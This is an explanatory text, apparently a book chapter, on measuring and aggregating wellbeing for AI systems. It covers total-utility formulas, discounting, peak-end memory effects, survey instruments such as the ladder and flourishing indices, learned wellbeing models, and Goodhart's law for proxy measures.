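In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would record the height of a person's pleasure at every instant and draw it as a curve. The amount of happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what we have to assume for this calculation to be right. They call the height of the curve "instant utility", meaning how good or bad an experience feels at the time. The value of the whole experience is its "total utility". They make three assumptions:

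1. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the total.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch of an experience with a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Given a technical condition about continuity, they prove that these assumptions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

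Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the function v turns ratings into values. A higher rating never gets a lower value, and a neutral moment gets zero.

The formula needs v because a rating of 8 may not mean twice as much pleasure as a rating of 4. Suppose someone can have one hour at 8 or two and a half hours at 4. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the longer experience has the higher total, 10 to 8. If v turns 8 into 12 and leaves 4 alone, the shorter one has the higher total, 12 to 10. Ratings that only put moments in order can't show which version of v is right. To do without v, Kahneman and colleagues also assume that raising the ratings of two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change their ranking. In effect, one extra point then means the same amount of pleasure anywhere on the scale.

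The third assumption is that moments are separable, which means that each stretch contributes to the total independently of the others. A strenuous walk seems to contradict this, because it is worth less to someone who spent the morning playing tennis than to someone who spent it at a computer. The paper's answer is that the curve measures feelings, not activities. Tired legs make the walk feel worse, so the afternoon's scores already include the effect of the morning. Similarly, a safari adds to the total again whenever the traveller enjoys telling friends about it. A designer who gives every walk 3 points and every book 2 can't use this answer, because those points are assigned to activities.

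The formula is also neutral about time. It counts only the hours a person spends at each level of feeling, regardless of their order or dates. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the case for adding with a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two, each injection adds its own pain to the total.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin offer the formula for cases where someone has already decided that feelings are the right thing to judge by. They don't claim that feelings are all that matters in life. They also suggest reading total utility as what a benevolent social planner would want to maximise, which is close to what a machine with a wellbeing objective is meant to do.

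### The hedonist's case against short-term pleasure

Anyone who accepts this sum has a reason to give up some pleasures. Epicurus wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that we pass over many pleasures when they would lead to more discomfort, and accept many pains when they would lead to a greater pleasure. Bentham's list leads to the same conclusion because it includes duration and fecundity, so someone using his calculus would study for the exam and skip the party.

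The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who defended hedonism, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person should care equally about all parts of her life. She can reasonably prefer a pleasure today to a bigger one next year if the later one is less likely to happen. But she shouldn't prefer it just because it comes sooner, since the same pleasure would feel as good next year as it would today.

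Crisp's reply to the experience machine relied on what Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure get less of it. Sidgwick didn't think this refuted hedonism. A sensible hedonist can take up chess for pleasure and then forget about that aim while she plays. Sidgwick thought people could do this fairly easily once they understood the danger.

The paradox applies less directly to a machine that seeks pleasure for somebody else, because the machine doesn't have to enjoy the chess. It could plan a life full of absorbing interests for her. But it would run into the paradox if it interrupted her every ten moves to ask how much she was enjoying the game. It would also misjudge chess if it relied on her first month, when she mostly loses.

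### How discounting changes the choice

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two plans for a man's next hundred days. On plan A, he borrows money for a ten-day holiday, worth +6 a day, and then worries about the debt for ninety days at −1 a day. On plan B, he spends ten tedious days sorting out his finances, at −1 a day, and then enjoys ninety comfortable days at +3 a day. Plan A totals (10 × 6) − (90 × 1) = −30 and plan B totals −(10 × 1) + (90 × 3) = 260, so a hedonist who adds up the days will choose B.

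Now suppose the assistant uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies each later day's value again. If the factor is γ and u(t) is the value of day t, counting the first day as day 0, the score becomes

Σₜ γᵗ u(t)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the second day counts 90% as much as the first, the third 81%, and the eleventh, when the holiday is over, only 35%. The table gives the scores for four discount factors.

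| Daily discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | −30 | 260 | B |
| 0.99 | 3.5 | 151.9 | B |
| 0.95 | 36.3 | 27.5 | A |
| 0.9 | 35.6 | 3.9 | A |

The choice switches at a factor of about 0.956. The assistant is a hedonist in every row and gives each day the same value from row to row, so the choice changes only because the horizon does.

A cut-off has the same effect. If the assistant counts only the first 27 days, plan A scores higher, by 43 to 41. If it counts 28, plan B scores higher, by 44 to 42. So a designer who reviews the man's mood after two weeks will recommend the holiday, but will recommend the paperwork if the review comes after two months.

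Discount factors are easy to misjudge because even a number close to 1 can heavily discount the distant future. A daily factor of 0.99 gives the right answer here, but it makes a day one year from now count for about 2.6% of today, which is low enough to make a nursing course look like a bad choice for most people. The length of each step matters too. If a chatbot applied 0.99 to each message instead of each day, everything more than a hundred messages away would count for less than 37% of its full value. Engineers often train reinforcement learners with a factor slightly below 1, partly because it keeps an endless sum finite. A system can therefore acquire a short horizon for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of wellbeing.

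Many economists think discounting future utility is compatible with rationality. Kahneman and colleagues suggest this is because economists study decisions, which people make at a particular time, when immediate results look bigger than distant ones. The total pleasure in an experience doesn't depend on the moment from which it is viewed. They add that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. The best defence of discounting is that the future is uncertain, but this justifies a discount only as large as the uncertainty. A daily factor of 0.9 would make sense if the man had a 10% chance of dying every day.

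### What people remember

A machine could avoid adding up moments by asking people afterwards how an experience went. The answers are easy to collect, but they contain very little information about how long the experience lasted.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same 60 seconds, then 30 more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water still hurt, but less for most students. Half the students did the short trial first. All expected a third trial, and they chose which of the first two to repeat.

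The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, so anyone who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen the short one. But 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one. In a replication where students didn't have to rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 made the same choice.

The ending seems to explain this. Throughout the main experiment, students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

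In what the researchers call the peak-end pattern, people judge a past experience mostly by averaging its most intense moment and its last one, and they largely neglect its duration. In an earlier experiment, people read series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19, but it lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. People who see a long and a short series side by side almost always notice that the longer one is worse. They make the mistake when they judge each series separately, as we usually do with memories.

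Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use this pattern. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the instrument's tip rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before the doctor removed it. This caused fairly mild discomfort, and patients didn't know which version they had. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. In the final minutes, the ratings averaged 1.7 in the modified group and 2.5 in the normal one. Afterwards, the modified group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

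The researchers also hoped that better memories would bring more patients back for their next colonoscopy. Over about five years, 53% of the modified group returned, compared with 48% of the normal group, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, they estimated that the modification raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The adjustment is reasonable because the normal group included more patients with abnormal findings, who had more reason to return. But the effect appears only after adjustment, and the confidence interval barely excludes no effect, so this is weak evidence that better memories changed what people did.

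The neglect of duration is well supported. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found that the duration of an experience had essentially no effect on how people judged it afterwards. The peak and the end together correlated with those judgements at 0.58, but the average of the whole experience predicted them about as well. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment alone and 0.33 for the final minutes alone. Saying that people remember only two moments is therefore an exaggeration. Memory seems to be a decent guide to an experience's intensity but a very poor guide to its duration.

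Most of these experiments used short, unpleasant episodes in which people just had to sit still, but something similar happens in ordinary life. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their daily lives with their later judgements of the same periods. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced the later judgements, though the size of the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question.

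A hospital that optimised patients' memories would therefore have almost no reason to shorten a procedure from forty minutes to twenty, as long as the last few minutes were gentle. A travel company that optimised customers' memories would spend its money on one spectacular day and a good last evening, and would have little reason to make the holiday two weeks long instead of one.

### The experiencing self and the remembering self

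Kahneman later described this as a conflict between the experiencing self, who lives through each minute, and the remembering self, who looks back and decides what to do next. If their judgements of which trial was worse differ, an AI serving the student needs a way to decide which judgement to use.

*Back to Bentham?* has an example that favours the experiencing self. A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters, but the shocks are clearly bad for him. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice in the cold-water experiment a mistake, and it is the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, though the students remembered more than he did.

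The medical case is harder. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to leave them with a better memory. But patients who had experienced both versions would probably prefer to repeat the longer one, and we usually trust people more when they have tried both options. The researchers doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should take priority. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats the doctor's choice as a real moral problem, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma.

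A hedonist can answer this problem fairly well, because remembering is itself an experience. If a gentler ending spares a patient a week of dread before her next appointment, that week counts, and so do the extra years she gets if the appointment finds a cancer early. She might reasonably accept another minute of mild pain for these benefits, but her low rating of the procedure doesn't justify it. The cold-water experiment had no such benefits, so a machine acting in the students' interest should have chosen the short trial.

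The remembering self's judgement deserves some weight. A woman who has just finished a marathon may be glad she ran it even though most of the four hours were unpleasant. This doesn't seem to be a mistake, since she may think the race was worth more than the feelings it contained. The point doesn't depend on a memory that ignores duration, because someone with a perfect record of every moment could still doubt that adding them up gives the value of a life.

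### Two lives with the same total

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, but improves through years of struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, but declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. We can suppose that for every moment in one life there is an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say that the improving life is better. If that belief is even reasonable, then it isn't true by definition that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments.

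He supports this by pointing to how we read biographies. After the first few chapters about a happy childhood, we think we know how well the child was doing, but we also think that nearly everything about the value of the life is still open. If wellbeing simply added up, we could already count those fifteen good years toward the life's total value.

Velleman rejects the explanation that later years count for more. He suspects that a politician who knew only that he would have ten years of success wouldn't much mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. But the politician would mind if he learned that success in his thirties would end in a sudden fall, while success in his fifties would reward a long climb. On Velleman's view, what matters is how events are related in the story of a life, because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones.

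In Velleman's best example, you have ten unhappy years with your first husband or wife. In one version of your life, you then divorce and are happily married to someone else. In the other, the unhappy years lead to a happy marriage with the same person, and you come to see those years as its foundation. Even if each day of the first life is as good for you as the same day of the second, he thinks the second life is better because your early efforts were rewarded and not wasted.

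This example is a stronger objection to adding up wellbeing than the improving and declining lives are. A designer could account for those lives by giving extra weight to later years or to upward trends. But the two marriages have exactly the same curve of wellbeing over time, so any formula based only on the curve gives them the same score. Velleman concludes that a person has two kinds of interest, in being well off at particular moments and in having a good life, and that we can't calculate the second from the first.

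### Replies in defence of the sum

The shape-of-a-life hypothesis holds that an improving life is better than a declining one. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible but asks what would explain it. Defenders of adding up wellbeing can accept that people prefer improving lives and explain that preference without accepting the hypothesis.

People who favour adding up wellbeing can say that we don't really imagine equal totals. An old man whose life has gone downhill usually knows it, and he compares every bad day with what he has lost. A woman whose life is improving enjoys her hopes as well as her successes. If we leave the regret and hope out of the scores, the improving life will seem better because of its direction, when in fact it contains more pleasure. A separate chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that we should add the good and subtract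 the bad, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience.

People who favour simply adding up wellbeing can also reply by citing the peak-end experiments. People prefer painful episodes that end gently, even when these contain more pain, but almost everyone agrees this is a mistake once they see the two episodes side by side. Perhaps we prefer improving lives because we apply the same habit to a whole life instead of a ninety-second episode. This reply makes intuitions about our own retirement less trustworthy, but it doesn't explain the marriage example, where the peaks and endings are identical. Some people also still prefer the improving life after seeing two whole lives side by side, whereas the students in the experiments usually stopped making their mistake when they could compare the episodes that way.

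Another option is to keep the sum but change how each moment is valued. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) develops a theory on which the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments, while trying to do justice to the relationships between them. For example, if an election victory is worth more after twenty years of failure, we could add the extra value to the day of the victory. The totals for the two marriages would then differ, because a happy day in the repaired marriage would score more than an equally pleasant day in the new one. However, this makes wellbeing harder to measure. Two people could feel exactly the same and live in the same circumstances today, yet have different scores because of what happened to them in 1995, so a sensor could not determine their scores from their faces.

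Velleman would object that how well off someone is today depends only on today. We usually talk as if this were true, but it isn't obvious that a theory of wellbeing has to be consistent with it.

A more radical reply holds that only whole lives go well or badly, and that people have no level of wellbeing at particular moments. On this view, a woman's migraine this afternoon is painful and makes her life worse, but she has no level of wellbeing at three o'clock. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, points out that the distinction matters for anyone who thinks that things are good only when they make somebody better off, because "better off" could refer to a moment or to a life. If moments have no wellbeing, then a machine that tries to raise people's wellbeing right now is pursuing something that doesn't exist. This would matter less to hedonists, who could still add up pleasures directly,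 because pleasures happen at particular times.

Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about its life as a whole. He infers that its good and bad moments don't add up, and that no sequence of moments can be better for a cow than another. This would mean that a day of agony is no worse for a cow than a minute of agony followed by a day in a field. That is very hard to believe, which suggests that at least some of the badness of pain adds up, whether or not the sufferer can think about the total.

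A mixed view, on which pleasures and pains add up but the relationships between events also matter, seems more plausible than either extreme. It is hard to decide how much weight those relationships should get. For example, the retired teacher's assistant told her to drop her village history because she would enjoy gardening more. A planner that adds up the wellbeing in her remaining days ignores the ten years she has already spent in archives. An economist would ignore them too, since letting time already spent influence a decision is the sunk cost fallacy. On Velleman's view, finishing the book would redeem those ten years and abandoning it would waste them, so she has a reason to continue that the sum leaves out. But the same reasoning could keep someone in a miserable marriage for another ten years in the hope of redeeming the first ten, and Velleman offers no formula for telling when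 to stop.

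## What can be measured: feeling, satisfaction and flourishing

Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would draw the curve of someone's pleasure. No such instrument exists, so researchers mostly have to ask people how they are. The answer depends a good deal on the question, because someone can be cheerful this afternoon, disappointed with their life and still have good friends. A designer who picks a questionnaire for an AI to optimise also picks a rough theory of wellbeing, even if she doesn't mean to.

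National statistics offices have faced the same choice. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises them to treat life evaluation, feelings and eudaimonia as separate components of subjective wellbeing, each with its own measures.

### Asking about feelings

Experience sampling comes closest to measuring Edgeworth's curve. A phone app asks people at random moments, usually several times a day, how they feel right then, for example on a slider from very bad to very good. Because the moments are random, the average of a person's answers estimates the average height of their curve while they are awake. A hedonist who trusts the scale can multiply that average by the number of waking hours to estimate total pleasure. But people tend to ignore the app while they are driving, quarrelling or having sex, so it probably misses some of their best and worst moments.

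Kahneman and four colleagues introduced a cheaper method, day reconstruction, in 2004. People divide the previous day into episodes, note when each began and ended, and rate from 0 to 6 how strongly they felt various emotions during each one. The researcher subtracts each episode's average negative rating from its average positive one, then averages the results, weighting each by the episode's length. Suppose a woman's one-hour commute scores 2 for positive feelings and 3 for negative ones, and her two-hour dinner with friends scores 5 and 1. Her average for the three hours is (1 × −1 + 2 × 4) / 3, or about 2.3.

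This largely avoids the duration neglect that distorts people's memories of colonoscopies, because she only has to remember when dinner started and finished, and the researcher multiplies her rating by its length. She still has to remember how dinner felt, but that is easier after a day than after a year.

### Asking about life as a whole

The American psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the best-known measure of life evaluation in the 1960s. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. Gallup asks this question in its World Poll in well over a hundred countries, usually with a new sample each year, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average scores. In a similar measure, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, also from 0 to 10.

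These questions suit a desire theorist better than a hedonist, because each person compares her life with the one she would most like to have. She also decides how much weight to give work, health and love, though she may do this badly because she has about five seconds to answer.

*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the two questions across three large international surveys and finds that they produce different distributions of answers and different country rankings. The differences vary between countries and surveys, so no simple correction converts one question's results into the other's. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program suggests that the ladder makes people think of money and status, which is plausible because people mostly hear about ladders in connection with careers or property.

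Life satisfaction is the measure with the most official support. Close to 90% of OECD member states collect it, and they have converged on a standard question. Their measures of feelings and eudaimonia are still less standardised. The 2025 guidelines cut the core questionnaire to three priority measures, which should make it easier for countries to collect comparable data. For now, a designer who wants to train an AI on decades of national data will mostly find answers to one question about life satisfaction.

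### Asking about flourishing

Carol Ryff, an American psychologist, thought that measures of happiness left out much of what earlier writers had meant by a good life. In 1989 she published scales for six things: self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, a sense of purpose, personal growth and the ability to manage one's surroundings. People rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, and each scale has its own score. The original version had 120 statements, and a common short version has 18. Researchers typically give people the questionnaire once, or repeat it after months or years.

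Ryff's scales suit perfectionists because someone who is often unhappy can still score well if she is learning, has close friends and knows what she is working towards. But like any list, the scales reflect the values of whoever wrote them. People score higher on autonomy if they trust their own opinions against the consensus, which many families would consider a fault.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed a shorter index in 2017. It has two questions for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability. People answer each question from 0 to 10, and the index is the unweighted average. The two happiness questions cover life satisfaction and usual mood, so each of these simpler kinds of measure makes up a twelfth of the index.

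The list of domains resembles an objective list theory, but every answer is the person's own opinion, so a bully can give himself a 10 for always promoting good. The other character question is whether people can always give up some happiness now for more later. The folk hedonist who went to the party before her exam should score badly on this question, though that would lower her overall score by at most ten-twelfths of a point.

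### Does money make people happier?

The best-known case of these instruments giving different results concerns income. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. The survey included the ladder and yes-or-no questions about whether people had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, sadness and stress during much of the previous day. People with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder across the whole income range. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

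Matthew Killingsworth got a different answer with experience sampling. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated their feelings on a continuous scale. Average feeling rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income, including above $75,000.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers helping to settle the dispute. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) found a plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Their unhappiness eased as income rose to around $100,000 and then hardly changed. For most other people, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes.

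The three researchers mainly blamed the yes-or-no questions for the earlier result. A man whose mood improves from 7 out of 10 to 9 will probably say both times that he felt happy yesterday, so the 2010 questions could detect misery but not degrees of happiness. A machine that optimised those answers would stop improving his mood at 7, while one that optimised the slider ratings would continue.

None of this shows that a pay rise would make a particular person happier, because people with high incomes differ from others in many ways. Median happiness was also only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. But the choice of measure could easily change what an assistant recommends. If a woman earning $90,000 has to choose between a promotion and getting home by five every day, an assistant trained on the 2010 ladder results would have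 a reason to favour the promotion, while one trained on the 2010 mood results would count the extra money as no benefit.

### Rankings that change with the question

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries. Richer countries tended to do well on life evaluation and financial security, but often did worse on meaning, relationships and helping others. Sweden, for example, ranked second of the 22 on life evaluation but 19th on meaning, according to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program.

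Sweden's average scores are similar across these measures. Bittár's *Flourishing in Sweden* reports averages of 7.20 on the ladder, 7.09 for life satisfaction and 7.03 for happiness, and Sweden's average on the flourishing index without the money questions is 7.04. Sweden's rank changes from one measure to another because people in other countries answer the questions so differently. In the 2023 Gallup World Poll, the average ladder score across the same 22 countries was 5.91, but their scores on the flourishing index without money average about 7.4. Those figures come from separate surveys, so the gap is only approximate. Still, many people seem to place themselves around the middle of the ladder while reporting good friends and a strong sense of purpose.

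A planner that maximised ladder scores would have good reason to imitate Sweden, while one that maximised the flourishing index might prefer Indonesia, which came first. Neither should copy a country too literally, because correlations may not be causal. In the United States, for example, people who had grown up with money troubles reported more meaning as adults, and a planner that assumed the hardship caused the meaning would make children poorer. VanderWeele and colleagues also caution that the negative relationship between national income and meaning doesn't show that growth destroys meaning.

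They also warn against ranking countries by their average scores, because translation, survey methods and how people tend to answer all affect the scores, but an AI given only the averages won't have this warning.

### Scales, zero points and weights

People use rating scales differently. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from a treatment, but one would go from 3 to 8 and the other, who avoids extreme answers, from 5 to 7. If a hospital's AI can treat only one of them and maximises the total score, it will choose the first. These habits matter much more when a system compares individuals or countries than in a large randomised trial, where both groups will contain similar mixtures of people. Japan had the lowest flourishing score of the 22 countries. A preference among Japanese respondents for the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because VanderWeele and colleagues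 found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions.

The neutral point is harder to find. The rule for adding up feelings over time gives a neutral moment a value of zero, but zero on the ladder means the worst possible life. Suppose a treatment would give a patient ten more years at step 4. If a life at step 2 is neutral, the treatment adds 10 × (4 − 2) = 20 units of wellbeing. If step 5 is neutral, it adds 10 × (4 − 5) = −10, and an AI that literally maximised wellbeing would refuse to provide it. We can't tell from the patient's answer of 4 which neutral point is right.

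Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a measure that avoids some of this trouble, the share of time during which a person's strongest feeling is negative. For the woman with the commute and the dinner, that share is one hour in three. She only needs to know which of her feelings was strongest, so it doesn't matter much whether she calls a bad commute 3 or 5. The drawback is that a machine minimising this share would gain nothing by making a good dinner better or a terrible afternoon merely bad.

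An index also needs weights, just as an objective list does. VanderWeele's index weights every question equally, which is easy to explain but is still a decision that friendship and money matter equally. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it, and they publish the results with and without it.

| Country | Average without money questions (position) | Average with money questions (position) |
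|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 6.87 (19th) |
| Hong Kong | 7.17 (16th) | 7.12 (11th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

We can work out roughly how much weight on money it takes to reverse a comparison. The two averages imply that Indians scored about 4.1 on the money questions and Swedes about 7.4. If money has weight w and everything else shares the rest, India and Sweden tie when

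7.43(1 − w) + 4.1w = 7.04(1 − w) + 7.4w

which gives w ≈ 0.11. Anyone who gives money less than about a tenth of the weight should conclude that Indians are flourishing more than Swedes, and anyone who gives it more should conclude the opposite. The index gives it a sixth. Reasonable people could defend 5% or 20%, and a survey of how Indians and Swedes are doing can't decide between them.

### Wellbeing functions learned from raters

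A survey describes people's lives as they already are, but an AI choosing between actions needs to predict how each action would affect those lives. The model that produced the trolley scores was an early attempt at this. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained it on the utilitarianism part of their ETHICS dataset. Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the point of view of a typical American. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs that caused substantial disagreement. One of the roughly 23,000 remaining pairs ranks learning that you have cancer on your wedding day as worse than learning it on your birthday.

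The model gives each scenario a score U. If raters found scenario s₁ more pleasant than s₂, training reduces the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss gets smaller as the better scenario's score rises above the other's. In effect, σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that raters would prefer the first scenario. A bigger gap means a more confident prediction about the order, not necessarily a bigger difference in pleasure. For example, the gap between a biscuit and no biscuit could be large if everyone agreed that the biscuit was slightly nicer.

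The model scores pulling the trolley lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9. The gap is 3.3, so the model predicts with about 96% probability, σ(3.3), that raters would rank pulling the lever as more pleasant. The minus signs mean very little, because adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues say the result is in keeping with utilitarianism. But raters had judged how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, who here is most naturally the narrator holding the lever. The model may have learned only that watching three people die is more unpleasant than watching one die.

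Some of the model's other scores were wrong. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9, and it rated everyone on Earth dying as better than the narrator having a severe car accident. The most accurate model ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67.4% of pairs in a set chosen to be difficult. Guessing would get 50%. Models have improved a lot since 2020 and would probably avoid the mistake about prize money, but they would still be rating very short stories.

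Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, did something similar with silent internet videos that lasted about 14 seconds on average. They asked raters which of two clips other raters would find more pleasant, and kept a pair only if at least eight of nine agreed. The best model chose the more pleasant clip 86.7% of the time, but put lists of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time. The researchers hoped that such models could replace watch time as the goal of video recommenders, since people often keep watching things that make them angry or envious. That would be an improvement, but guessing how a stranger will react to a 14-second video is very different from measuring that person's wellbeing. The researchers advised against using their annotations in deployed systems, partly because most raters were American and the labels don't account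 for differences in culture or personality.

A learned wellbeing function is more useful for flagging harmful actions than as a goal to maximise. *Happiness* describes an "artificial conscience", a separate model that penalises an AI's actions when their predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. This model could have caught Alexa's suggestion about the charger without precise scores. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, because the training method doesn't determine which scores count as bad. The model could also miss an assistant slowly talking a child out of learning the piano, since each conversation might be pleasant.

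Developers now use comparisons like these mainly to train chatbots, with raters judging answers instead of experiences. Other researchers have moved from pleasantness towards flourishing, and some have built benchmarks that score models for supporting it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose flourishing as a technical target for AI, but want users and communities to decide what it means for them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure that combines survey answers with behavioural and administrative records. They say that nobody has yet calibrated its weights against data and that it isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward. Both papers use a better concept of wellbeing than the video study did, but neither has anything like that study's trained model, which can score a new clip almost immediately.

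### Fast signals and slow ones

A developer can find out how a new feature affects people's moods the same day, but its effects on their friendships, competence or sense of purpose may take months or years to appear. The delay occurs because things like friendships change little in a fortnight. The measurement itself can be quick, since anyone can answer VanderWeele's twelve questions on flourishing in a few minutes.

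We can estimate how much this matters with a standard rule for experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two versions of a product, a developer needs about 16s²/d² people per version, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Suppose version A immediately raises mood by 0.3 points and version B raises flourishing by 0.01 points a week. If s is 2 for mood and 1.5 for flourishing, the numbers are:

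| Effect | Length of test | Difference to detect | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on mood | 2 weeks | 0.3 | about 710 |
| B on flourishing | 2 weeks | 0.02 | 90,000 |
| B on flourishing | 1 year | 0.52 | about 130 |

If version B's improvement continues, after a year its effect will be larger than A's and easier to detect. But a company that tests each change for two weeks on a few thousand users will detect A's effect and miss B's. It will keep A and drop B, even if everyone at the company cares more about flourishing than mood. Repeating this for every change would gradually turn the product into one that improves people's moods.

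Waiting a year also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one update. By then the company may have released 26 more, and some users will have changed jobs, started relationships or moved house. The company could keep a group of users on the old version for comparison, but few companies would want to do that for every change. A system that learns from each conversation is biased even more towards quick signals, because it may have finished learning before the slow ones arrive.

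Researchers who study flourishing also have to wait years for some answers. In the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study, average flourishing was roughly flat between ages 18 and 49 and higher among older people. This could mean that life gets better with age, or that today's young adults are worse off than their parents' generation and will stay that way. A single year's answers can't distinguish between these explanations, even with 200,000 people. The study is surveying the same people every year, and data collection will run until 2027, according to Kousta (2025) in *Publishing the findings of the Global Flourishing Study*.

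## How optimising a partial measure reduces what it leaves out

A company that tests each update for two weeks measures users' mood but not their friendships. Trying to raise measured mood can damage those friendships if the system uses up something they also need, such as users' evenings, whereas only measuring mood need not harm them.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the name of Goodhart's law to this remark. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can affect a measure of wellbeing:

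- Regressional: the proxy differs somewhat from the target, so picking the highest scores partly means picking the luckiest errors. An app that keeps whichever of fifty evening classes got the best mood ratings may well keep one that people happened to rate on a sunny day.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the target in the ordinary range but not far outside it. Eating out with friends once a week may make someone happier, but an assistant that books a restaurant every night will leave him tired and short of money.
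- Causal: the proxy and the target occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. People with close friends laugh a lot, but showing a lonely man funny videos doesn't give him close friends.
- Adversarial: somebody else games the proxy. A care home that gets more funding when its residents report being happy can coach them before the inspector arrives.

Regressional failure is usually the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its cost in a simple case, where the proxy equals the target plus an independent error and both follow a bell curve. On average, each extra point of the proxy brings this many extra points of the target:

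Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

If the target and the error vary equally, an evening class that scores 6 points above average is really only about 3 points better than average. The class with the highest score is still the best choice.

This reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution). If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores will come almost entirely from errors rather than from good classes.

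### Leaving something out altogether

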